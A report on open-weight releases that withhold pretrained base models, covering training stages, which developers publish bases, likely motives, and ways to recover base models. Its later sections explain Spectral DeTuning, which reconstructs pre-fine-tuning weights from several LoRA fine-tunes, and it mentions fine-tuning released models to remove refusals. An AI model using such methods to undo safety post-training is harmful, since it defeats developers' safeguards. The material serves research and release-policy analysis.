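# Releasing Post-Trained Language Models While Withholding the Pretrained Base Model

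## How a base model is trained and then turned into an assistant

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models that anyone can download and run, but did not release the base models it made them from. Within two weeks Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published a version of the smaller model that he had fine-tuned to write like a base model, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025).

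A base model is a language model that has finished its main training on general text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It continues whatever text it is given. The chatbots and reasoning models that most people use have also had post-training, in which the developer teaches them to follow instructions, reason step by step or refuse certain requests. Some developers publish only the post-trained model. The effects of each training stage determine what a developer keeps out of reach by withholding the base model and what it only makes a little harder to get.

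### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

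Training applies the same operation to real documents. At each position, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 1.39 for a probability of 25% and about 0.69 for 50%. The program then slightly adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that determine what the model computes, to lower the penalty. The smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion weights. Nobody has to label the documents. The model learns grammar and facts because they help it predict the next token, and *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes the result of this kind of training as linguistic fluency and broad world knowledge.

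A person who types "What is the capital of France?" wants an answer, but a base model treats the prompt as the opening of a document. On the web, a line like that often appears in a list of quiz questions. *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the model page Morris published under the username jxm, shows the prompt continued with, "Who is the president of Peru? How many ounces are in a pound?" The text moves on to Harry Potter and the Winter Olympics without answering anything. It came from Morris's base-like model, because OpenAI has not published its own base model, but it fairly represents the style. An assistant given the same prompt replies that the capital of France is Paris.

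A base model may well have the name of France's capital in its weights. Someone who types "The capital of France is" will probably get "Paris", because such sentences usually continue that way. Using a base model largely means writing the start of a document in which the wanted text would naturally come next.

### Pretraining and mid-training

Developers tend to say little about their training data. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss data as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, from which it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good worked example because Ai2 describes its training data much more fully and publishes the data and code along with the weights.

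Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens: 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% computer code, and the rest mostly mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.04%. Making the base model used over 90% of the project's computing.

The name "general text" is slightly misleading, because developers select and reweight this material. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents, discarded 84.6% of them with filters for problems such as spam, adult sites and excessive repetition, and then removed duplicates until 9.7 billion remained. They sorted these by topic and quality, gave extra weight to science and software, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A base model therefore imitates the web as its developer selected and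 weighted it, and base models from two developers will continue the same prompt differently. The team also kept all chat transcripts and sets of questions and answers out of pretraining. They reasoned that there is too little of this material to matter at that scale, and that its outsized effect on test scores makes it hard to judge the other data.

Mid-training is a shorter training run on selected data. The term is new, and *OctoThinker* (2025) and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) both note that it has no agreed definition. Each gives its own, but both place mid-training between pretraining and post-training, and both say it uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), mid-training usually aims to improve mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of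 longer texts while preserving the model's general competence.

For Olmo 3 this stage took 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. About a third of the data was still web pages and PDFs, but of higher quality than before. Most of the rest was code, synthetic mathematics, and questions with answers. The figures that Ettinger and colleagues give add up to 6.1% for instructions with responses and 8.3% for thinking traces, which are worked solutions that reason step by step towards an answer. The model still trains by predicting the next token.

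This small stage can change a model's abilities considerably. The Olmo team tried two versions of it on an intermediate model. One left out mathematics, code and thinking traces, and the resulting model scored 27.5 on the team's mathematics tests. The other concentrated on those and left out instructions and question-answering. The resulting model scored 60.8 on mathematics but dropped from 78.1 to 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside the sciences. In another comparison, the team removed only the instructions and thinking traces and kept the total amount of data constant. The average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8, and the mathematics score from 48.7 to 43.1. These scores are for the base model before any post-training, so a developer who wants a strong base model has good reason to include assistant-style material in its training data, though people dispute whether the result should still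 be called a base model.

Chat models rely on special tokens, reserved symbols that mark where a speaker's turn begins and ends and that never appear in ordinary text. When the team left these tokens in the mid-training examples, the model began to produce them in its own output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. Most of that drop occurred because the grading software could no longer find the answers. When the team wrote the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The team settled on plain line breaks between messages and left the special tokens for post-training.

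Ai2 completed the Olmo 3 base model with a final training run of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, which extended the length of text the model can take in from 8,192 tokens to 65,536.

### Post-training

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes it as the stage in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but each document is now a request followed by a good response, laid out in the chat format with its special tokens. The examples determine what kind of assistant the model becomes. Ai2 made two assistants from the same Olmo 3 base. It trained a reasoning model on examples with long thinking traces, and a quicker conversational model on direct answers and examples of function calling, in which the model writes a command for outside software to carry out.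 After this stage, the model answers a user's question instead of continuing with more questions.

Imitation gives the model examples of good answers but no examples of what to avoid. Preference training adds pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. A common method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Preference training can change quite specific behaviours. For the conversational version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues controlled the length of the answers in the pairs to encourage concise replies.

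In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes attempts at a problem and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. Training then makes the attempts that passed more probable. Nobody supplies an example answer and only the outcome counts, so the model can pick up ways of working that it was never shown. The most visible of these is long reasoning. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller gpt-oss model writes over 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on average, according to OpenAI. The gains can continue for a long time. Ai2 resumed this stage for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and ran it for 21 more days on 224 processors. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, reports improvements of more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions.

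Developers can vary this sequence. Ai2 also released the RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not list its own stages, but it says that it post-trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3, an earlier reasoning model. It says this taught the models to reason and to use tools such as a web browser and a Python interpreter. During post-training, OpenAI also taught them to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice.

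Post-training takes much less time than training the base model. For the larger Olmo 3 model, training the base model took about 47 days and turning it into a reasoning model took about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings.

### Checkpoints and open-weight releases

While a model trains, the training program periodically saves the current weights to disk as a checkpoint. Each later stage of training starts from a checkpoint saved in the stage before it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later stages of a small earlier model, OLMo 2 1B. Mid-training started from the checkpoint that Ai2 saved at step 1,907,359 of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning started from the last mid-training checkpoint, preference training started from the last supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, and reinforcement learning continued from there in two rounds. The rerun also saved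 checkpoints every 1,000 updates in mid-training and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning.

A developer with a post-trained checkpoint has therefore normally had the base model on disk as well, and withholding the base model means leaving its weights out of the upload. A base model can come from more than one training run. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ai2 merged the weights of two mid-training runs that differed only in their random seed, because the merged version scored better than either.

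In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights for download, but not necessarily its training data, code or earlier checkpoints. Ai2 publishes all of these, but most developers do not. The weight files are small enough to share easily. The smaller gpt-oss checkpoint is 12.8 GiB, because OpenAI stores most of its weights at 4.25 bits each, and it runs on machines with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI's download page for the model, *gpt-oss-20b*, gives a single command that fetches the weights.

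A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The copies run on users' own hardware without further contact with the developer, and taking down the original page does not affect them. When a company instead serves a model from its own computers, it can change the model, filter inputs and outputs, or close an account. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals, and that the company would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. Publishing a base model is also irreversible, while a developer that withholds one can still publish it later.

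### Changing a model cheaply, and measuring the change

Anyone who has the weights can continue training them. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a model with billions of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the signal passing through the network. LoRA leaves such a matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices, which are the only thing that trains:

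W' = W + BA

In gpt-oss, the signal at each position in the text is a list of 2,880 numbers, so W could have 2,880 rows and 2,880 columns, for a total of 8,294,400 weights. Most of the smaller model seems to consist of matrices this size. It has 24 layers with 32 sub-networks each, and three such matrices per sub-network would come to 19.11 billion weights, close to the 19.12 billion that OpenAI reports for that part of the model. With a rank of 16, matrix A has 16 rows and 2,880 columns and reduces the 2,880 incoming numbers to 16. Matrix B has 2,880 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 back to 2,880. Each holds 46,080 weights, so there are 92,160 to train, one ninetieth of the number in W.

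In exchange for this saving, BA can change what W does in at most 16 independent directions, because everything it adds has to pass through those 16 numbers. It is still a full-sized matrix and can change every entry of W. After training, one can permanently add BA to W, which gives an ordinary set of weights of the same size as before.

Researchers often measure how much two models' outputs differ using the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all tokens, of P × ln(P/Q), which is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P favours. Suppose that after "What is the capital of France?" a base model gives 50% to "Who" and 50% to "Paris", while an assistant gives them 10% and 90%. With the base model as P, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. With the assistant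 as P, it is about 0.37, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which model was P.

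## Which open-weight releases leave out the base model, and why

OpenAI announced gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025), the announcement, is a little more specific about post-training than the model card. It describes a supervised fine-tuning stage and a large reinforcement learning stage, similar to those OpenAI used for o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The announcement does not mention the weights from before those stages.

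Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at Ai2, reviewed the release the same day in *gpt-oss*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. He wrote that anyone following the field would have expected OpenAI to withhold the base models, but that the omission matters a good deal to researchers. He also expected researchers to find the two released models awkward because both are sparse, meaning that only a small part of the model runs for each token, and OpenAI stores most of their weights at low precision. He thought researchers most needed dense base models, which use every weight for every token, with 1 to 7 billion weights. He expected people to keep using Qwen almost exclusively for those. He suggested that if OpenAI wanted researchers' goodwill, it would have to accept more risk and publish things that are easier to modify, such as the base models.

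Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has a mixed record of releasing base models. In April 2025 it released Qwen3 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights. It published base versions of six, leaving out the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the largest dense one, Qwen3-32B. In Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), Lambert praised the release for including base models, then added a correction on May 4, the day he learned that two were missing. People who wanted to train the 32B model further noticed too. Over about six months, users opened six threads asking for its base version on the model's discussion page at Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their open models.

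Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published a base model with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) lists K2-Base alongside two instruction-following versions and a reasoning model. The equivalent list for the next generation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, contains only the finished model. K2-Base is a poor substitute for the missing K2.5 base model because Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing to pretrain K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, according to a passage from its technical report quoted in Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). That is more than twice the amount of data used in all of Olmo 3's pretraining.

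Kimi K3 followed in the summer of 2026, with 2.8 trillion weights and a new architecture. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) gave July 27 as the release date. Moonshot also released a technical report, fast code for parts of the model and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). On the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company says it is releasing "the full Kimi K3 model weights", but it describes only the finished model's weights there and does not say that it is holding anything back.

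DeepSeek, also Chinese, did publish its base models. The download table on its V4 model card lists a base model for each finished model, V4-Flash (284 billion weights) and V4-Pro (1.6 trillion). NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) dates this preview release to April 23, 2026, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes a later official version that replaces it.

DeepSeek's table also shows that the base models mostly use 8-bit numbers, while the finished models mix 8-bit with 4-bit. OpenAI and Moonshot AI likewise introduced 4-bit weights during post-training, the former for most of gpt-oss and the latter from supervised fine-tuning onward. Their unpublished base models therefore probably have higher numerical precision than the released weights.

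| Developer | Model | Release | Base model published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B-A3B | April 2025 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 32B, 235B-A22B | April 2025 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | No |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | 2025 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | None listed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-9B | Early 2026 | Yes |
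| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, V4-Pro (preview) | April 2026 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None listed |

The releases listed here don't show a general move away from publishing base models. Moonshot offered one for K2 and has listed none for the two generations since, but Alibaba and DeepSeek both published base models in 2026. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since DeepSeek released a base model with 1.6 trillion weights and OpenAI withheld one with 21 billion. Raschka has the impression that "many companies only share their fine-tuned models these days". He offers this as a guess about why the American start-up Arcee AI compared the base version of its Trinity Large with that of GLM-4.5, an older model, rather than a more recent one. His roundup of early 2026 includes a counterexample, Cohere's small multilingual model Tiny Aya, which came with a base model. There are too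 few releases here to tell whether he is right about the industry as a whole.

### What there is to withhold

A "no" in the table can mean different things. Qwen3-235B-A22B is the clearest case of a developer withholding a base model that exists. Alibaba reported test scores for the base model when it launched Qwen3. A user on Qwen's page for the finished model pointed this out and asked for both missing base models to reproduce the scores, check predictions of how performance grows with size, and fine-tune on other kinds of text, such as novels. The reply was "Patience, young Padawan". Moonshot AI explains in *Kimi K2 Base* that when it compared Kimi K2's base model with those of its competitors, it tested the older Qwen2.5-72B because Alibaba had not released the 235B model's base checkpoint.

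In other cases, a developer publishes a "base model" that has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. Lambert calls the label "very messy" in Interconnects because of what developers add during mid-training. He adds that no lab has published research on what makes a base model useful to others, so he assumes that each lab shapes its pretraining to suit its own later stages. Olmo 3 is an example of such a mixture, since instructions and thinking traces made up about a seventh of its mid-training data. But Ai2 also publishes the earlier checkpoints, so anyone who doesn't want that material can start from one saved before mid-training.

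It is hard to tell how Qwen3.5-9B-Base was trained. Alibaba describes the checkpoint on Qwen's page for the model as the "pre-trained only model", but the overview on the same page gives the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second phrase may describe the Qwen3.5 family and be left over from the finished model's page. A developer who wanted a clean starting point for further training asked on the page about supervised fine-tuning, preference training, safety training and tool use, as well as any mid-training on chats or reasoned solutions. The developer would accept extra training on code, papers or mathematics as part of pretraining, but not training on examples of an assistant answering. A model that is "pre-trained only" in Alibaba's sense could still have been trained on such examples.

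Two companies have dealt with the ambiguity by publishing more than one base model. ByteDance released two Seed-OSS bases, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without. Arcee AI released an ordinary base for Trinity Large and an earlier checkpoint without instruction data, which it named "TrueBase". Users of either model can choose how much assistant-style training they start with. The missing bases of other models, if they become available, may already answer questions.

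The remaining possibility is that no ordinary base model exists, as some people suspected of gpt-oss soon after its release. A commenter on Hacker News (2025) passed on speculation that OpenAI had trained the whole model from scratch on the outputs of its other models. The commenter found that gpt-oss knew little about the world and was poor at basic website code, and quoted someone who compared it to Phi, a series known for its heavy use of synthetic training text. VentureBeat reports similar complaints from critics, who thought synthetic data would explain why the models were good at mathematics and coding but worse at creative writing and general knowledge.

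Nobody has confirmed the speculation, and OpenAI's own account goes against the strong version of it. OpenAI describes pretraining on text and post-training as separate stages. It used large-scale distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, but that could have happened at either stage, and the company has not said how much of the pretraining text came from other models. According to VentureBeat, Morris's base-like version reproduced passages from published books word for word. This is also some evidence against the strong version, because a model trained only on other models' outputs would be unlikely to do that unless those outputs quoted the books at length.

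OpenAI very probably has a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, but it is unclear how much that checkpoint resembles a typical base model. If synthetic explanations and solutions made up most of the pretraining data, it would continue prompts in the style of a textbook or chatbot more often than a web page, and people who want a base model for its varied human prose would be disappointed.

### Stated and inferred reasons

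OpenAI gave no reason for withholding the base model when it announced gpt-oss. Its help page for the two models doesn't give a reason either, although it answers questions about fine-tuning and whether the models count as open source. Moonshot offers no explanation on the K3 model card. Every motive below is therefore an inference about why developers withhold base models, even where a developer has voiced the underlying worry about open weights in general.

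OpenAI has explained its worry about misuse more fully than its other concerns. Before releasing gpt-oss, it simulated an attacker by using its in-house tools to train two versions of the larger model that no longer refused requests, one on biology data and one on cybersecurity data. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method. Neither version reached the danger level that OpenAI calls "High". According to OpenAI's model card, existing open models already came close to the modified gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The company says these findings informed its decision to release.

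Those reasons explain why OpenAI published the finished models, but not why it withheld the base models. OpenAI's test already assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals, and the company judged the result acceptable, so a base model's lack of refusal training would not by itself make it too risky to release. If OpenAI withheld the base models to prevent misuse, it must have seen some further danger in them, which it has not named. Whether withholding them would keep such a danger out of reach is a separate question.

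The legal risk from memorised text is a more plausible reason for a company with legal counsel to withhold a base model. Lambert writes in Interconnects that American developers face many open lawsuits, in areas such as copyright, and cannot "un-release" a model. He was writing about open models in general, but the argument extends easily to base models, because a plaintiff could give one the opening of a book and let it continue. VentureBeat reports that Morris tried six book excerpts on his base-like version and it reproduced three. OpenAI has never connected the missing base models with copyright. Other developers' releases don't fit this explanation especially well either. Ai2 is American and publishes its base models, while Alibaba and Moonshot, which are less exposed to American courts, have left some out.

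A developer might also withhold its base model to deny competitors a good starting point. Interconnects notes that the leading base models' scores had become similar by April 2025 and sees post-training as the main difference between models, since training a model to reason could raise a test score from the 40% range to the 80% range. A company that is good at post-training could take a rival's best base model, post-train it and release a competing product without paying for the pretraining.

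Alibaba's choices fit this motive rather well. Only two Qwen3 models, the 235B and the 32B, went through the company's full post-training sequence: examples of long reasoning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then preference-based reinforcement learning. The smaller models went through a shorter process, which Lambert thought consisted mostly of imitating the larger models' answers. The 235B and the 32B are also the only two whose base models Alibaba withheld. This evidence is circumstantial. Alibaba may have withheld them just because they were its strongest models, and it has published base models for the rest of the range, which competitors can and do build on.

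It is harder to believe that OpenAI withheld the gpt-oss base models mainly to hinder competitors, because the Apache 2.0 licence it chose lets anyone sell products based on gpt-oss or use its outputs to train another reasoning model. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* suggests that OpenAI made gpt-oss open-weight rather than fully open-source because a rival could use the training data and code to work out how its technology functions. However, that guess concerns data and code, which a base model does not contain.

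Support costs would be the least persuasive explanation for withholding the gpt-oss base model, because OpenAI does not support people who run the released models either. On its help page, it refers them to the Hugging Face community and the makers of the software they use, and accepts bug reports only for its own example code. The launch took more work, because OpenAI arranged for the models to run on more than a dozen hosting services and software packages from the first day. A base model with the same architecture would run on most of that software with little change, though someone would still have to test it, document it and take public responsibility for it.

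Avoiding confusion among users is a better explanation, though again no developer has cited it. OpenAI aimed the announcement at developers, companies and governments that want to run a model themselves, and it emphasised following instructions, reasoning and using tools. Interconnects concludes that the release was meant mainly for businesses that want to try an "open source AI model", with researchers second. A business that downloaded the base model by mistake and asked it a question would get more questions back instead of an answer. However, Alibaba and DeepSeek avoid most of this confusion by adding "Base" to the model's name.

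Demand for base models also seems too low to outweigh these concerns. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's list of K2 models showed about 4,700 downloads for the base model, compared with 96,300 for the original instruction-following version and 220,000 for the reasoning model. A developer could reasonably decide from these figures that uploading a base model was not worth even a small legal or commercial risk. However, downloads are a poor measure of a base model's value, since a lab can download it once and train a model from it that many thousands of people use.

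## What it means to recover a base model

According to VentureBeat, Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to the next token, "with some error". He does not claim to have OpenAI's original weights, and a person could recover the distribution without getting any closer to them. People also talk of recovery when they have only regained an ability the base model had. These goals differ a lot in difficulty, and each needs its own test.

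### Three goals and how to test for them

Weight recovery means obtaining the numbers in the withheld model. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, define success exactly. Call the base model's matrix in layer j Wⱼ and the attempted reconstruction Wⱼ*. The attempt succeeds with precision ε if

‖W₁ − W₁*‖ + ‖W₂ − W₂*‖ + … < ε

where the double bars stand for the size of the difference between two matrices. A sensible ε has to be very small, because a finished model's weights are already close to those of its base. *Shadow-FT* (2025) puts the average difference between the base and instruction-following versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at less than 2%. Someone could therefore upload the finished model unchanged, call it the base model and be off by under 2%. A method has recovered something only if it gets much closer than that.

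Distribution recovery means obtaining a model whose next-token probabilities are close to those of the base model, whatever its weights. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a definition that fits in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, where they call it "inverse alignment". A developer post-trains a model on one dataset, and someone else then modifies the post-trained model using a much smaller dataset. The inverse alignment succeeds if the distance between the modified model and the model before post-training is at most ε. The limit on dataset size rules out pretraining again.

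The definition works with any measure of distance. A good choice is the KL divergence at each token, with the base model as P, averaged over a fixed collection of texts. The tester has to specify the texts, because a model might match the base on encyclopedia articles and still respond to questions like an assistant. In their theory, Ji and colleagues use the compression rate, which depends on how well a model predicts a dataset on average. This is a looser test, because two models can have the same average penalty on a dataset even though one predicts the code better and the other predicts the prose better.

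Capability recovery means regaining a particular ability or piece of knowledge. Testing for it requires a task on which the base model did better than the released one. The new model passes if it reaches the base model's score, within a stated margin. It would also pass if someone had taught it the ability from scratch with new data. That doesn't matter to a developer worried about what people can do with the model, but it makes the result almost useless to a researcher who wants to know what the base model had learned.

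A model can easily pass the distribution test perfectly and fail the weight test. In each layer of the smaller gpt-oss model, a small component called a router picks which of 32 sub-networks to run for each token. Suppose someone swaps two sub-networks in a base model with this design, along with the router's entries for them. The router still picks the same sub-networks, so the outputs stay the same and the KL divergence is zero, but the weights stored in those two positions are different. The sub-networks in each layer can be ordered in 32 factorial ways, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and there is no way to tell from the outputs which order OpenAI's file uses.

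A model can regain a capability lost in post-training without recovering the base model's weights or output distribution. In *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) blended the weights of base and finished models in different proportions and tested the blends on 21 language tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the base model scored 59.4, the finished model 58.3, and an equal blend 61.9. The blend more than recovered the small loss from post-training, though its weights differ from the base model's and its probabilities must too, since identical probabilities would have produced the same score.

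Blends of the base and finished models scored higher than either one alone for 17 of the 18 models tested, though some of the gains are under half a point, and İrsoy and colleagues chose the best proportion using the same tasks they report. The blends were worse at open-ended requests. For Llama-3 8B, the blend's win rate against a version of GPT-4 was 15.8 points lower than the finished model's. Making a blend requires both sets of weights, so the method doesn't help someone who lacks the base model.

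In nine of the 18 models, the post-trained version scored higher than the base model, so there was no lost ability to recover on these tasks. Anyone who claims to have restored an ability should first show that post-training had reduced it.

### Why one released checkpoint is not enough

Call a matrix in the released model W', the matching matrix in the base model W and the change that post-training made D:

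W' = W + D

An outsider knows only W'. If the released value of a weight is 0.70, the base value could have been 0.69 with a change of +0.01, or 0.72 with a change of −0.02. The same is true of the whole matrix, because any W satisfies the equation if D is set to W' − W. More computing power doesn't help, because every candidate W fits W' exactly.

An outsider can rule out implausible candidates by assuming that D is small, but that assumption also makes the released model itself the best guess, because the smallest possible D is zero.

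Knowing that the developer used LoRA would not be enough to determine W either. If D has rank at most 16, then W is W' minus a matrix of rank at most 16, but there are infinitely many such matrices, and a single release gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Recovering weights from several LoRA fine-tunes

The problem can be solved when several models share the same base. In the same way, a reader with three copies of a page, each with one wrong word in a different place, can recover the original by taking the majority word wherever the copies differ. With only two copies, the reader could see where they differ but not which one was wrong.

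LoRA changes nearly every entry in a matrix, so a simple vote on each weight would fail. But each change is confined to a few directions, and different fine-tunes usually change the matrix in different ones. Horwitz and colleagues use this in a method they call Spectral DeTuning. Given n fine-tuned matrices W'₁ to W'ₙ, it looks for one shared matrix W and n separate changes M₁ to Mₙ that make this total as small as possible:

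‖W'₁ − (W + M₁)‖² + … + ‖W'ₙ − (W + Mₙ)‖², where every Mᵢ has rank r or less

The limit on the rank rules out a wrong W, because a wrong W leaves differences whose rank is higher than r. Matrices of rank r cannot match those differences exactly, so the total stays above zero.

Finding W and all the changes at once is hard, but finding either is easy if the other is known. The method therefore alternates between them:

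1. Take the average of the fine-tuned matrices as a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each fine-tuned matrix and keep only the r strongest patterns in what remains. These are the new estimates of the changes.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its fine-tuned matrix and average the results to get a better guess at W. Then go back to step 2.

Step 2 uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices, each weighted by a number called its singular value. Truncating the SVD means keeping only the r terms with the largest singular values. The result is the rank-r matrix closest to the original.

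Suppose there are five fine-tunes. The first average is W plus a fifth of each change. Subtracting it from the first fine-tuned matrix leaves four fifths of M₁, minus a fifth of each of the other four changes. If the changes are of similar size, M₁ dominates this remainder, so the strongest patterns mostly belong to M₁. Removing these patterns brings the next average closer to W, which makes the next estimates of the changes more accurate.

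Horwitz and colleagues found that the method could converge slowly or inaccurately at high ranks, so they started it at rank 1 and raised the limit whenever progress stalled. An attacker doesn't need to know the rank in advance. Subtracting one fine-tuned matrix from another cancels W and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two LoRA ranks. By comparing many pairs, the researchers worked out every rank correctly in hundreds of combinations. The subtraction also shows when a model came from a different base, because the difference then has full rank.

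They tested the method on models whose original weights were public, so they could check the recovered weights. For the language model Mistral-7B, they made 15 supervised fine-tunes, each on a random 80% of the same set of conversations, and then gave each one preference training. For the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, they downloaded fine-tunes that users had posted publicly. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error in the weights, averaged over the matrices. A figure lower by 1 means a squared error ten times smaller.

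| Model | Fine-tunes used | One fine-tune, left as it is | Average of the fine-tunes | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised stage | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference stage | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |

In the supervised stage, the method reduces the typical error in a weight from about 0.00005 to about 0.000000006. It also restored the models' behaviour. The distance between Stable Diffusion's images and the original's fell from 0.514 to 0.009 on a measure of how different two images look, and the recovered Mistral wrote responses very similar to the original's. The method needs no training data and doesn't have to run the model. It took less than five minutes for Mistral on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

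A small weight error didn't always mean similar behaviour. The preference-stage models had the lowest weight error in the study, yet their text matched the original only once the method used eight fine-tunes.

Spectral DeTuning recovers a model's actual weights, but it cannot recover the withheld base of gpt-oss from fine-tunes of the released models. It recovers the model from which all the fine-tunes were made. Applied to a dozen LoRA fine-tunes of gpt-oss-20b, it would recover gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can already download. It could expose the withheld base only if OpenAI had published several LoRA fine-tunes made directly from that base. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had released several versions of a model aligned with LoRA. They presented the attack as a warning about two trends that had not yet combined, releasing models in several versions and using LoRA in post-training.

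The method also depends on the changes having low rank. In a test on an image classifier with a fixed number of fine-tunes, the logarithm of the error rose from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, which is about as bad as leaving a fine-tune unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning puts no limit on the rank, so every candidate W fits every release, as with a single checkpoint. Horwitz and colleagues leave this case open and call it "probably" the hardest.

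Someone with several fully trained versions of a model could still average them without assuming anything about rank, but this helps little. If the changes were unrelated, averaging 12 models would cut the squared error by a factor of 12. For the supervised Mistral models, the squared error fell by a factor of about four, presumably because similar training data had moved the weights in similar directions.

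Nobody appears to have published a method that recovers the base from a fully fine-tuned model, but some later research suggests that the change has a structure worth exploiting. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions increased the largest singular values and hardly changed the rest. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) adds that the strongest patterns stay stable during fine-tuning. An outsider could therefore guess that the released matrix has much the same main patterns as the base, with somewhat different singular values. That narrows the search, but the outsider still can't tell from the released matrix how much each singular value changed.

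The rest of the change may be harder still to guess. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats the change as a low-rank part that serves the task plus a remainder that behaves like random noise. Its method separates the two by starting from the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, so it requires the base model. Random noise has no pattern that an outsider could use to remove it from a single matrix. The low precision of gpt-oss's released weights has also removed any finer detail that the base weights had.

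### Working back from the probabilities

Distribution recovery avoids the question of which weights are the right ones, but it is also ambiguous. Post-training usually balances making good answers more likely against staying close to the starting model. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) summarises the process as a penalty for failing to imitate examples, a penalty for violating preferences and a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, though it notes that this description is schematic.

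A simplified version with only a reward and a KL penalty has an exact solution. Let q(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, p(y) the post-trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL(p‖q)

where b sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible p, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That means r(y) − b ln(p(y)/q(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

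p(y) ∝ q(y) × exp(r(y)/b)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that depends on its reward. When the penalty is weak (small b), the reward can change the odds a lot.

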